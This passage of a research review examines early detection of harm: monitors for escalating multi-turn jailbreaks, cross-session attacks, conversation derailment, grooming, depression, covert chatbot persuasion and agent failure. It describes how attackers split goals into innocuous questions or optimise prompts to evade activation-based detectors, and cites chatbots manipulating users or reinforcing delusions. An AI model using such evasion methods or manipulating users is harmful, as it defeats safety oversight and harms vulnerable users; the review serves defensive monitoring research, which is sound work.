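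Raghu and colleagues tested it on 201 customer-service runs by an agent based on Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidence was nearly always 90% or more. Rescaling the confidence figures to match actual success rates changed the AUROC by only 0.01 but raised the trajectory score by 5.67. The original forecasts scored far worse than forecasting the average success rate every time, and the rescaled ones scored only 0.008 better than that baseline. The size of the improvement depends partly on how the researchers capped forecasts of 100%, because the logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast of 100% is infinite.

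The guarantee also requires weights that don't depend on the outcome, but in practice the researchers calculate them from each run's actual length, which can depend on the outcome. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 4 steps and half fail after 30. The first step then has a weight of 0.4 in the successful runs but 0.065 in the failed ones, so the forecast of success with the best expected score at step 1 is 86%, when the true probability is 50%. Giving each step number the same weight in every run would fix this. The score also includes forecasts made after the onset, so a study of early warning should add up only the steps before the onset.

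### What a study should report

A study that claims to give early warning should report at least:

- how it defines the event and who marked the onset
- the false-alarm rate on new harmless trajectories, with a threshold fixed beforehand
- the share of all harmful trajectories with an alarm at least one turn before the onset, and the same for longer lead times
- the same figures for random alarms, for the turn number alone and for a simple text classifier
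- whether anyone had already reacted when the alarm came
- how many harmful trajectories the test contained.

Suppose that, of the 30 harmful conversations the shop's monitor flagged, it flagged 12 at least two turns before the refund, another six just one turn before, and 12 in the same turn as the refund or later. Recall is still 75%, but the monitor gave early warning in only 18 of the 40 harmful conversations, or 45%. Random alarms with the same 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged about two of the 40, if harmful conversations are no longer than others. With so few cases, the true share of early warnings could be from about 30% to 60%.

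## Can escalating jailbreaks be caught before the model complies?

On stored attacks, the SafeDream monitor raised an alarm about one turn before the model complied, but it also flagged 7% to 8% of harmless conversations. In an audit, a monitor with a similar alarm rule missed nearly nine in ten successful jailbreaks. Early warning works only if the first turns contain a detectable sign of the attack, and the attacker has a good deal of control over whether they do.

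### Why a monitor needs memory

An escalating jailbreak begins with harmless or ambiguous messages that make a later request look like the natural next step. Li and colleagues, whose survey *SoK* covers 45 multi-turn attack methods, tested whether this build-up matters or whether the length of a conversation alone makes a model more likely to comply. Against GPT-4o, asking directly for something harmful succeeded 12% of the time, and rewording the request after each refusal succeeded 18% of the time. Leading up to the request gradually, in a conversation of similar length, succeeded 71% of the time. Three other models showed the same pattern. Because the attack depends on the order of the messages, a monitor has to track earlier turns to recognise it.

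The survey sorts attacks by how much a defender has to see to tell them apart from harmless conversations. One message is enough for some attacks, but the intent behind an escalating attack usually becomes clear only from the whole conversation. *SoK* recommends that researchers report the earliest point at which a monitor could identify the harmful goal.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes, as a starting point, that a monitor should step in by the time some of the messages so far, taken together, amount to a harmful goal. In some attacks, the goal becomes identifiable only at this deadline, which leaves no room for early warning. With agents, even this deadline may be too late, because an agent can do smaller harms, such as obtaining login details, several requests before the one that completes the plan.

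### How SafeDream works

Yan and colleagues' SafeDream runs after each user message, before the chatbot replies. It passes the conversation so far through Qwen2.5-7B, a language model whose weights are left unchanged, and records the model's internal activity at one layer as 3,584 numbers. It then reduces these to a *safety state* of 69 numbers. Five measure how strongly the activity points in directions that earlier research linked to refusing harmful requests. A small trained network computes the other 64.

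Another small network converts each safety state into a risk score. A CUSUM, the running total described earlier, compares these scores with the average for harmless conversations and adds up the evidence. SafeDream raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold.

If the total is fairly high but still below the threshold, SafeDream simulates eight hostile and eight harmless continuations of the conversation, each three turns long. It uses a *transition model*, a network trained to predict the next safety state from the earlier states and the user's messages. SafeDream draws the simulated user messages at random from past attacks or past harmless conversations and handles them as lists of numbers, so it doesn't have to generate any text. The whole step takes less than a tenth of a second.

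SafeDream then compares the average running total at the end of the hostile continuations with the average at the end of the harmless ones. Suppose the alarm threshold is 10, the current total is 7, and a gap of 5 between the two averages triggers an early alarm. If the hostile continuations end at 15 on average and the harmless ones at 6, the gap is 9 and SafeDream raises the alarm. If the hostile ones end at only 9, the gap is 3 and it waits.

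The simulations estimate how easily the model would comply if the user turned out to be hostile, not what the user will do. So an innocent user can also trigger an alarm by leading the model into a vulnerable state.

### About one turn of warning

Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with the five turn-by-turn guard models described earlier and with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that they had retrained to resist attacks. They counted a refusal by a retrained version as an alarm.

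| Collection | Conversations | SafeDream's AUROC | SafeDream's false-alarm rate | SafeDream's lead time in turns | Guard models' lead time | Retrained models' lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | about 30,700 | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 | −0.59 to −0.07 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| SafeDialBench | about 4,000 | 0.912 | 6.6% | 1.20 | −0.89 to −0.18 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| SafeMTData | about 1,700 | 0.915 | 8.0% | 1.06 | −0.68 to −0.35 | 0.23 to 0.31 |

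The guard models had higher false-alarm rates than SafeDream, at 11.5% to 23.8%, so SafeDream did not beat them by raising more alarms. The comparison with the retrained models is less clear, because the best of them, TARS, had fewer false alarms than SafeDream on all three collections, and the researchers didn't compare lead times at equal false-alarm rates.

The lead times probably leave out missed attacks. On XGuard-Train, the paper reports that SafeDream raised an alarm before each rival in 94% to 99% of attacks, but caught only 88.7% of all attacks. Both can be right only if the 94% to 99% figure excludes attacks that SafeDream missed.

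To stop SafeDream from relying on topic, the researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic as each attack, with a similar number of turns. But different programs wrote the attacks and the harmless conversations, so SafeDream could still use differences in style to identify attacks. Shuffling the turns helps check this because it changes their order but keeps their style. Shuffling lowered the AUROC on XGuard-Train from 0.908 to 0.633, which suggests that SafeDream relies mostly on order, though some of the drop may have occurred only because shuffled conversations were unfamiliar to the network.

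A network that treated every turn separately scored 0.517, barely above chance, which Yan and colleagues take as proof that single turns are not enough. That result probably exaggerates the weakness of judging turns separately, since the guard models also did so and scored 0.65 to 0.82 on the same collection.

### What each part contributes

The researchers also removed parts of SafeDream one at a time and repeated the test on XGuard-Train.

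| Version | Recall | Lead time in turns | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| No simulations | 75.4% | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| Only hostile simulations | 86.2% | 1.01 | 25.6% |
| No running total | 93.8% | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| No transition model | 83.0% | 0.30 | 9.8% |
| No refusal directions | 78.8% | 0.33 | 15.5% |

The simulations account for about half of the lead time. Comparing hostile with harmless continuations matters because hostile messages can make almost any conversation look dangerous. The running total delays alarms but prevents many false ones.

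The version with only hostile simulations had a false-alarm rate more than three times that of the complete system, yet almost the same F1 score (0.889 against 0.891). On the same mix of conversations, its F1 should have dropped to about 0.78, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from different data.

All the results come from one model with seven billion parameters. A different model would need its own refusal directions and a newly trained transition model, and SafeDream can't run without access to a model's internal activity. The attacks resemble those in SafeDream's training data. Three classifiers determined when the model had complied, so any errors they share also affect the results.

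### When the running total stays low

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. One was a conversation monitor that, like SafeDream, used a CUSUM. It raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks, even though the prompts came from public sources and nobody had adapted them to any defence.

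Pratap and colleagues traced the misses to attackers who split a harmful goal into ordinary questions. Each question scored about as low as a harmless one, so the CUSUM stayed low.

This doesn't directly contradict the SafeDream results. The audited monitor added up scores for individual turns, while SafeDream gets its scores from a model that has processed the whole conversation so far, and it also runs simulations.

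### Reading the whole conversation

Another approach is to train a classifier on complete conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with two levels. The first summarises each turn separately. The second compares up to 24 summaries and can also use individual words from the conversation. On 14,038 test conversations, the classifier caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. Replacing the classifier's second level with a simple average of the summaries reduced the share of jailbreaks it caught to 75.6%.

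The classifier doesn't read the chatbot's last reply, so it could be used to block that reply. But a conversation counts as a jailbreak if any reply was harmful, and the harmful one may have come much earlier. Hu and colleagues define an early alarm as the first turn at which the score passes the threshold, but they report no lead times. They measured the false-alarm rate by checking each conversation once, and it would probably be higher if the classifier ran after every turn.

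In about a fifth of the test set's 5,856 jailbreaks, no monitor could have warned before the hostile message arrived, though one could still have stopped the reply. In 729 of these, the researchers inserted one hostile turn late in an otherwise harmless conversation. In the other 469, only the user's final message turned a harmless discussion into a harmful request. The researchers generated more than half of all the jailbreaks themselves, so the proportion may be different in real use.

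*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules instead of a trained classifier. It records facts about each turn, such as whether the user has set a harmful goal and whether the chatbot has given detailed help, and checks them against ten forbidden patterns. Every pattern requires substantive help from the chatbot, so a suspicious question can't trigger an alarm by itself. The system therefore doesn't predict harm, but it can check each reply before sending it. It also records which rule and turns caused an alarm, which makes mistakes easier to investigate.

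### Stopping in the middle of a reply

A monitor can also act while the chatbot is writing. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records a model's internal activity for thousands of harmless and harmful instructions. As the model writes, a monitor scores how close its activity is to the harmful group compared with the harmless one. If the score stays too high for three tokens in a row, the monitor pauses the reply and has a language model judge the text so far.

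In tests of 12 types of attack on four models, the monitor lowered the average success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%. It usually stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for the slowest type. The success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, fell from 68–85% to 5–14%.

On one of the models, Liu and colleagues found that the monitor raised the false alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Without the second judgment, the rate on harmless test questions rose by 18.4 points. The harmful intent showed in the model's activity as it wrote, even when the prompt had disguised it, so this kind of monitor can catch attacks that show no earlier sign. However, it gives its warning a few words into the reply rather than a turn ahead.

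In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the text of a partial reply alone whether the full reply will be harmful. To create training data, they had four language models each continue every partial reply four times, scored the 16 results for harm, and used the average score as the target. If 12 of the 16 continuations were clearly harmful and the other four harmless, the target would be 0.75, even if the partial reply contained nothing harmful yet.

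On 813 harmful replies, the resulting monitor raised its alarm on time in 92.6%, late in 2.5%, and not at all in 4.9%. A rival monitor that looks for the point where text has already become harmful was on time in 89.9%, or about 22 fewer replies. Both flagged about 4.5% of difficult harmless replies. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence, so part of that sentence may already have reached the user. In 91% of cases, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the reply, so many alarms could have been based mainly on the user's request. To rule this out, Kavumba and colleagues would need to compare the monitor with one that sees only the request.

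### What one turn of warning is worth

SafeDream reads each message before the chatbot answers it, so blocking the harmful reply often doesn't require a warning one turn earlier. A guard model that needs to read the answer can also prevent harm if the operator withholds the answer until the guard has checked it.

The extra turn is more useful when each reply gives away part of the harmful content, but it may not be enough. SafeDream's alarms came too late on average when one classifier's flag was enough to count a reply as harmful. If that classifier was right, the user had received something harmful before the alarm.

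A turn also gives a slower, more accurate model time to read the conversation. A person rarely has enough time to do so unless the operator pauses the chat, because an automated attacker can send the next message within seconds.

Earlier warnings also mean more false alarms. Without the running total, SafeDream would raise about 5,900 more false alarms per 100,000 harmless conversations. Even the complete system raises too many for some uses. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, treats a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate as closer to what operators need than a 5% limit. To reach 1%, SafeDream would need stricter thresholds, which would make it warn later and catch fewer jailbreaks.

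If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 90 SafeDream alarms would be correct at the rates measured on XGuard-Train. The true share could be higher, because harmless conversations on the same topics as attacks are harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary chats. Still, alarms that are wrong this often are better used to start a second check than to refuse a user's request.

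### Attacks split across conversations

An attacker can split a harmful request across several conversations and combine the answers elsewhere. Memory of earlier turns doesn't help a monitor catch this if it checks only one conversation at a time. Some attackers instead run several versions of a conversation in parallel and continue the most promising one. This search looks unusual when the versions are viewed together, even though each may look ordinary alone.

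*Magnet* (2026) compared harmful requests sent in one message, over several turns, and across separate sessions with a new agent each time. When the requests were more spread out, fewer of the failed attacks failed because the model refused. Splitting up the requests made attacks more successful against some models but not others.

*Magnet* argues for tracking what each user has obtained across conversations over time. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) searches stored queries for related ones before judging a new query. Both approaches require the operator to keep and compare the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. A chemistry class working on the same assignment might look much like one person spreading questions over 30 accounts.

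*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares a group of accounts that pools its answers with a set of independent users whose visible traffic is identical. A monitor that sees only the traffic must treat both cases alike, so it either misses the group or wrongly flags the independent users.

Judging sessions separately also produces many false alarms. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which about 1,000 of roughly 1,100 sessions contain no part of an attack. A monitor that flagged 5% of those 1,000 would raise about 50 false alarms, and each correct alarm would reveal only part of a larger attack.

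### Attackers who adapt

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on stored conversations, so no attacker could respond to an alarm. The attacks in XGuard-Train adapt to the chatbot's replies, but not to a monitor.

Feedback can help attackers a great deal, and a monitor that makes the chatbot refuse at the first suspicion gives them some by revealing which message went too far. In an experiment in *SoK*, automated attackers with a fixed plan succeeded against GPT-4o in 54% of cases, those that adjusted their plan in 64%, and those that used several cooperating agents in 82%. The attackers differed in more than their use of feedback, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase.

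Attackers who know how a monitor works can design prompts to evade it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested HiddenDetect, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of danger. Attackers optimised their prompts both to jailbreak the model and to look harmless to the detector. They succeeded 81% of the time against one model and 90% against another, and the detector caught almost none of these attacks.

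These attackers needed access to the model's internal workings, which users of a commercial chatbot normally lack. The result is more worrying for openly available models, whose internal workings anyone can study. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full knowledge of their monitor might be able to evade it in the same way.

Defenders can adapt too. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examined a detector that had held attackers to a 0% success rate and found that an attack designed for it succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. The researchers then built a new detector based on unusual patterns in 15 measurements related to refusal. Even with full knowledge of this detector, the strongest attacker succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing power. To evade it, a prompt must suppress the model's tendency to refuse while keeping the measurements normal, and these two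 aims conflict. SafeDream also relies on refusal directions, so it might benefit from the same conflict, but testing this would require an attacker who can change each message after seeing the monitor's reaction.

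## Can manipulation and psychological harm be foreseen in a conversation?

The best programs are about 70% accurate at predicting whether an online argument will end in a personal attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Psychological harm from chatbots is harder to predict, and most research on it still describes the harm after it has happened.

The harm can arise in three ways. A person can manipulate another person, as when an adult grooms a child in a chat. A model can manipulate its user, for example by steering her toward an opinion without telling her. A user and a model can also reinforce each other, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's theory that his neighbours are spying on him, and he responds with a stronger version. A groomer has a plan, so a monitor can look for traces of it in his messages. When a user and a chatbot reinforce each other, there may be no plan, and each message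 may look like a reasonable answer to the one before.

### Arguments that end in an attack

The longest record of forecasts is for arguments between people. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) collected 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors, half of which ended in a personal attack. They paired each discussion that ended in an attack with a civil one from the same talk page to control for topic. A program read only the first comment and first reply in each discussion, then predicted which of the pair would turn hostile. It was right 61.6% of the time, while volunteers who tried the same task on 100 pairs were right 72% of the time.

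Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common before attacks, while greetings, thanks and softening phrases such as "it seems" were more common in discussions that stayed civil. When the future attacker had opened the discussion, the other person's reply also tended to be blunt, so the early signs came from both sides. Accuracy was 67.4% on the pairs in which the attack came after the fourth comment, so the signs also helped predict attacks that weren't about to happen.

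A moderator needs a forecast for each discussion, updated as comments arrive. CRAFT, the program that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built in 2019, makes a new forecast after every comment. It first learns from a large collection of unlabeled conversations how conversations usually continue, and then learns from labeled examples which ones are heading for an attack. Without the first stage of training, CRAFT did no better than guessing. The table compares CRAFT with the 2018 program and with Gemma 2, the most accurate of the 13 models that Tran and colleagues tested in 2025.

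| Program | Data | What it reads | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and phrasing, 2018 | 1,270 Wikipedia discussions | First comment and reply | 61.6% (choosing within a pair) | – | – | – |
| CRAFT, 2019 | 4,188 Wikipedia discussions | All comments so far | 66.5% | 77% | 44% | 3 comments |
| CRAFT, 2019 | 6,842 Reddit discussions | All comments so far | 63.4% | 78% | 51% | 4 comments |
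| Gemma 2, 2025 | 4,188 Wikipedia discussions | All comments so far | 69.2% | 75% | 37% | 3.6 comments |
| Gemma 2, 2025 | 19,578 Reddit discussions | All comments so far | 71.0% | 76% | 34% | 3.9 comments |

Progress has been slow. When Tran and colleagues reran CRAFT on the Wikipedia data under their own conditions, it scored 64.8%. A far larger and newer model scored less than five points higher.

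CRAFT's warnings can come early enough to be useful. In more than half of the Wikipedia discussions where it correctly predicted an attack, the first warning came at least three hours before the attack, and in 39% it came at least 12 hours before. A moderator could read the discussion in that time, but there is rarely time for this when a chatbot answers within seconds.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Half of the discussions in these datasets end in an attack, far more than in ordinary use. If one discussion in 100 ended in an attack, only about one in 45 of Gemma 2's alarms on Reddit would be correct. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that the threshold for raising an alarm should be stricter when attacks are rare, and that it is unclear whether moderators would accept missing more attacks as a result. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil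 (2026) reduce false alarms by not raising an alarm when the tension may still subside.

The history of an argument adds little to these forecasts. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil shuffled the comments in both training and testing, CRAFT's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on Reddit. Versions of Tran and colleagues' best models that couldn't use the earlier conversation lost at most 2.5 points. By contrast, SafeDream did much worse when researchers shuffled the turns of jailbreaks. Order may matter more there because an escalating jailbreak follows a plan, unlike an argument between two editors who lose their tempers.

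### Seeing the attack and seeing it coming

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) compared detection with prediction in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*. A classifier that read whole Wikipedia discussions, including any attack, was right 95.5% of the time, while the same type of classifier, trained to predict from everything before the final comment, was right 65.4%.

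They then tried to narrow the gap by simulating how the discussion might continue. A language model writes five possible continuations, a classifier judges each one, and the majority judgment becomes the prediction. The researchers first had to train the language model on real arguments because its safety training made it less likely to write insults. This method raised the accuracy of a classifier based on Mistral 7B from 64.5% to 71.4%.

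That result is for a forecast one comment ahead, made at a moment the researchers chose. A live monitor has to decide after every comment, without knowing which one will be the last. With only the first two comments, accuracy was between 54.5% and 56.4%, whether or not the program simulated the future. The method was 93.8% accurate on a Reddit collection, but the harmless conversations there all ended with a comment that had changed someone's mind. Conversations heading toward agreement are probably easier to tell from quarrels than ordinary disagreements are.

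Most of this work concerns two websites. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) extends it to discussions among programmers on GitHub, using summaries of how each discussion has developed. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) calls the transfer of forecasting models to new settings "heavily underexplored". A private chat with a chatbot differs more from a Wikipedia talk page than a GitHub discussion does.

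### Grooming

Grooming more closely resembles the chatbot manipulation people fear, because one side builds trust in order to exploit it. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) built a program that runs a classifier on the latest 50 messages each time a new one arrives. The program raises an alarm only if enough of the last ten results were positive, so a single odd passage can't trigger it. The best version caught 96% of grooming excerpts, and 82% of the excerpts it flagged were grooming. In complete grooming chats, which averaged about 2,000 messages, the median alarm came after 18 messages.

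These figures probably overstate how well the program works. The grooming chats came from an organisation whose adult volunteers posed as children, while the harmless ones came from other sites, so the program could have learned to recognise the volunteers or the site rather than grooming. The volunteers' chats also lack the threats and extortion found in real cases. Vogt and colleagues had little choice but to use them, since many countries forbid anyone outside a criminal investigation to obtain sexual chats with real children. They also had no complete harmless chats, so they measured accuracy on short excerpts and speed on full-length grooming chats.

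*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) retested the method on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless excerpts. The method flagged all 69 chats, but also about 250 of the harmless excerpts, so its precision was 21.5%. Precision dropped to 4.7% under a stricter rule that counts an alarm as correct only if it falls on a message that introduces sexual topics or works toward a meeting. Nearly half of the alarms in grooming chats fell on messages with no link to grooming, and another 29% came while the two people were exchanging personal details.

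The stricter rule has a serious drawback for judging early warnings. It counts an alarm as an error if the program raises it while the predator is still asking about school and hobbies, even though the alarm is correct and is the earliest useful warning. The program might have detected real signs in the opening messages, or it might only have recognized where the chat came from. To find out, researchers would need grooming chats and harmless chats from the same site.

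An and colleagues trained their program, SCoRL, on labels for individual messages and used reinforcement learning to teach it when to raise an alarm. Under the stricter rule, it reached 47.5% precision and 98.3% recall. Under the ordinary rule, a simpler program trained on the same labels did slightly better than SCoRL, with 63% precision against 55% and no missed chats. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the learned timing, unless one accepts the stricter rule.

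SCoRL wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the harmless excerpts, which averaged 36 messages, but two friends can exchange thousands. If each stretch of 36 messages carried an independent 0.5% risk of a false alarm, a harmless chat of 2,000 messages would have about a 23% chance of being flagged at least once.

Predators can also adapt to detection. Vogt and colleagues warn that if a program could declare a chat safe, predators would have a reason to begin with a long, harmless conversation. Their program therefore never stops monitoring a chat, which protects the child but creates more chances for false alarms.

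### Depression and self-harm

eRisk has tested early detection from people's posts since 2017, starting with depression and later adding anorexia, self-harm and gambling. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* that programs in the depression test now read the whole discussion around a person's posts, because a neutral sentence can reveal hopelessness when it answers a plea for support. *eRisk 2026* (2026) includes a separate task on detecting depression in conversation.

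Of Chiu's programs for the 2026 test, a version that read only the person's own posts had 71% precision and 66% recall. A version that also read other people's posts had 80% precision and 65% recall. But the extra context gave no improvement on the development data, so the gain in precision may be partly chance.

Chiu also trained a small network to decide when to raise an alarm. It beat a fixed threshold in development, but the two performed about equally on the official test. The base-size versions of the network had F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.72, and the threshold scored 0.72. Both methods required three confident readings in a row before raising an alarm, so that a single emotional post would not trigger one.

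Some false alarms were hard to avoid. During development, nine people without depression scored above 0.9 throughout. At least some of them wrote with empathy about depression, so this kind of monitor may flag people who are supporting others.

The median alarm came after eight discussions, which is early only in the sense that Chiu's program had processed little text. The eRisk data label a person as depressed without marking when the depression began, and the depressed users' histories in the 2025 data span more than four years on average. The program could not raise an alarm before the fifth discussion and often raised one almost as soon as it could, which suggests that the signs were present from the start. It detected an existing condition quickly, which is valuable, but it did not predict that someone would become depressed. To measure prediction of self-harm, a test would have to mark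 when the person came to harm.

### What the research on chatbots can predict

Much of the research on chatbots introduced earlier either starts from harm that has already happened or judges a finished conversation.

| Work | Material | Does it predict harm? |
|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | Logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them | No, it describes harm afterwards |
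| *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* | 185 reports of harm | No, it describes harm afterwards |
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | Twelve-turn conversations in which a delusion grows | No, the course of each conversation is fixed |
| *CogManip* | The user's views at the first and last turns | No, it measures the change afterwards |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Dialogues that may contain manipulation | No, it detects manipulation in existing text |
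| Li and colleagues' monitor | Models challenged on correct answers | Yes, but the event is a wrong answer |

Researchers can find possible warning signs in logs from harmed users, such as a romantic attachment to the chatbot, but they can't tell from those logs alone how well the signs predict harm. Suppose 80% of harmed users had told the chatbot that they loved it. That sign would be useless if 80% of equally heavy users who came to no harm had done the same, but informative if only 5% had. Researchers therefore need logs from both groups, including from people who depend on a chatbot for company and are content with it.

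In the staged conversations of *The Psychogenic Machine*, the delusion reaches each phase at a fixed turn. A monitor trained on them could predict the next phase by counting turns, which wouldn't work in real conversations because delusions don't develop on a fixed schedule.

Li and colleagues' monitor comes closest to a forecast. A model that abandons facts under scripted challenges may also agree with a user's delusion, but this is a guess because a person with a delusion may be sincere, friendly and persuasive.

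In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Neither that statement nor the company's May 2026 updates for recognising gradual risk show that OpenAI can predict which users will come to harm.

Conversation length would be easy to add to a hazard model, but it would need careful interpretation. Distressed people may talk to a chatbot for longer than others, so long conversations could go wrong more often even if the safeguards worked equally well throughout. To test whether safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, a developer could send the same risky message after a short and a long harmless conversation and compare the replies.

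### Does covert influence build up slowly?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the common worry that a chatbot could change someone's mind through many small nudges, none of them noticeable. A monitor would have to add up weak evidence over weeks to detect this kind of persuasion. In the experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

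This is good evidence against the idea that covert persuasion inevitably accumulates into a large effect. Over eight weeks, the chatbot had about a twentieth of the effect of one open conversation. However, it could argue only when the topic came up, so part of the difference may be because people received less persuasion. The average could also hide large effects on a vulnerable minority. If 2% of users had moved by 50 points and nobody else had moved, the average would still be 1 point.

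The result is weaker evidence about delusions, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against what people believed, while a chatbot that reinforces a delusion agrees with the user. The experiment also dealt with views on economic policy, which differ from beliefs about being watched or chosen and from emotional dependence on the chatbot.

The experiment suggests that a monitor for political persuasion should look for open attempts to persuade within single conversations, which are easier to detect than subtle nudges spread over two months. But if one conversation can move opinion by 21 points, a monitor that needs several turns of evidence may raise an alarm only after much of the effect has occurred.

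### Why time-to-event models struggle here

A hazard model requires an event that occurs at a definite time. A delusion or dependence may not begin at any single turn, as described earlier, and even in a careful study, researchers would often know only roughly when it began. If users filled in a questionnaire every Sunday, researchers could tell that a change had occurred between two Sundays, but not in which conversation. Statisticians call this *interval censoring* and have methods for it, but the lead time would still be uncertain by up to a week.

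The harm may also happen outside the chat. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil distinguish events within a conversation, such as an insult, from outcomes that researchers measure after it ends. A monitor can find an insult in the text, but it can't detect that a user has stopped taking medication, lost touch with friends or been admitted to hospital unless the user mentions it or someone links the chat to other records.

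Many psychological problems recur, but the hazard models described earlier cover only the first event. If a user has crises in March, June and October, a first-event model uses only the March crisis. Models of recurrent events can use all three, but they have to account for the first crisis changing the risk of the next, and for all three happening to the same person. Some users are already unwell when they send their first message, so there is no onset to predict.

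Finally, researchers have very few known outcomes to learn from. An and colleagues had 69 grooming chats in their test set, and the 2025 eRisk collection had 102 depressed users. Suppose one chatbot user in 10,000 comes to serious harm in a given month. A study would need to follow a million users for a month to expect 100 cases. If researchers learned of only one case in ten, they would need ten million users, and the other 900 cases would be wrongly labeled "harmless" in the data.

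### The privacy cost of watching

Monitoring for these harms requires reading some of people's most private conversations. For grooming, that includes the chats of children who are in no danger. If one chat in 10,000 involves grooming, a program with SCoRL's recall and false-alarm rate for short excerpts would flag about 48 harmless chats for every grooming chat it caught. If a person checks each alarm, a stranger will read those harmless chats too, some of which may be sexual conversations between consenting adults.

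Running the monitor on the user's own phone can reduce the exposure. It also works with end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company's servers from reading messages. Vogt and colleagues tested a smaller model designed for phones. It was less accurate than their best model, with an F1 score of 0.80 instead of 0.89, and it warned later, after a median of 44 messages instead of 18.

Training the monitor also raises a privacy problem, because someone has to collect the chats it learns from. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) proposes federated learning, in which each device trains on its own messages and shares only the resulting changes to the model. It combines this with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a particular person's messages. The noise also tends to make rare patterns, such as grooming, harder to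 learn.

Another option is to limit who sees an alarm. *A Privacy-Preserving Architecture for the Protection of Adolescents in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes a program that warns the minor first. A parent or guardian can see only the suspicious parts of the chat, and only if the minor has agreed. This respects the minor's privacy, but a predator who has won the minor's trust could persuade them to refuse.

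Chatbots are different because the company that runs the model usually processes every message anyway. Monitoring intrudes further on privacy when the company keeps conversations for months, links them to one person and lets staff read them. Detecting harm that develops slowly requires more of all three than filtering single messages. People who know about the monitoring may also stop telling the chatbot about their worst moments. The monitor would then miss some of the users most at risk, and its records would make them look safe.

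## Can an agent's failure or drift be foreseen while it is working?

Monitors can often predict which agent runs will fail, sometimes within the first few steps. But much of this success seems to come from recognising tasks that the agent usually fails. When researchers compare several runs of the same task, early predictions are barely better than guessing.

### How PrefixGuard raises an alarm

PrefixGuard, a monitor built by Huang and colleagues, turns each step of a run into a record with seven fields, including the action, the tool, its result and its status. It uses a language model only once, before monitoring starts, to work out from sample logs where to find these fields. The monitor then converts each record into weighted word counts, and a small network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 event types. The network learns whichever grouping best helps to predict failure, rather than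 using predefined types. A recurrent network reads the events in order and estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon.

Suppose a failed run has 20 steps and the horizon is three steps. In training, only steps 17 to 20 count as "about to fail". With an unlimited horizon, all 20 steps count. A longer horizon gives earlier alarms, but it labels many steps as risky before anything has gone wrong.

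Huang and colleagues set each alarm threshold using successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows the results for a horizon of three steps and for an unlimited one. Recall counts only alarms raised before the last step. Lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with misses counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Runs | Average steps | Recall (three steps / unlimited) | False-alarm rate | Lead |
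|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 6,047 | 9 | 51% / 66% | 7% / 9% | 4% / 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 10,832 | 16 | 100% / 88% | 12% / 11% | 17% / 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 10,951 | 32 | 74% / 70% | 9% / 10% | 6% / 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 34,397 | 37 | 96% / 88% | 10% / 11% | 22% / 62% |

Averaged over all the horizons tried, recall ranged from 56% on WebArena to 93% on τ²-Bench, and lead ranged from 15% to 39%. The rival methods also caught many failures, but their average lead was only 3% to 12%, so their alarms came just before the end.

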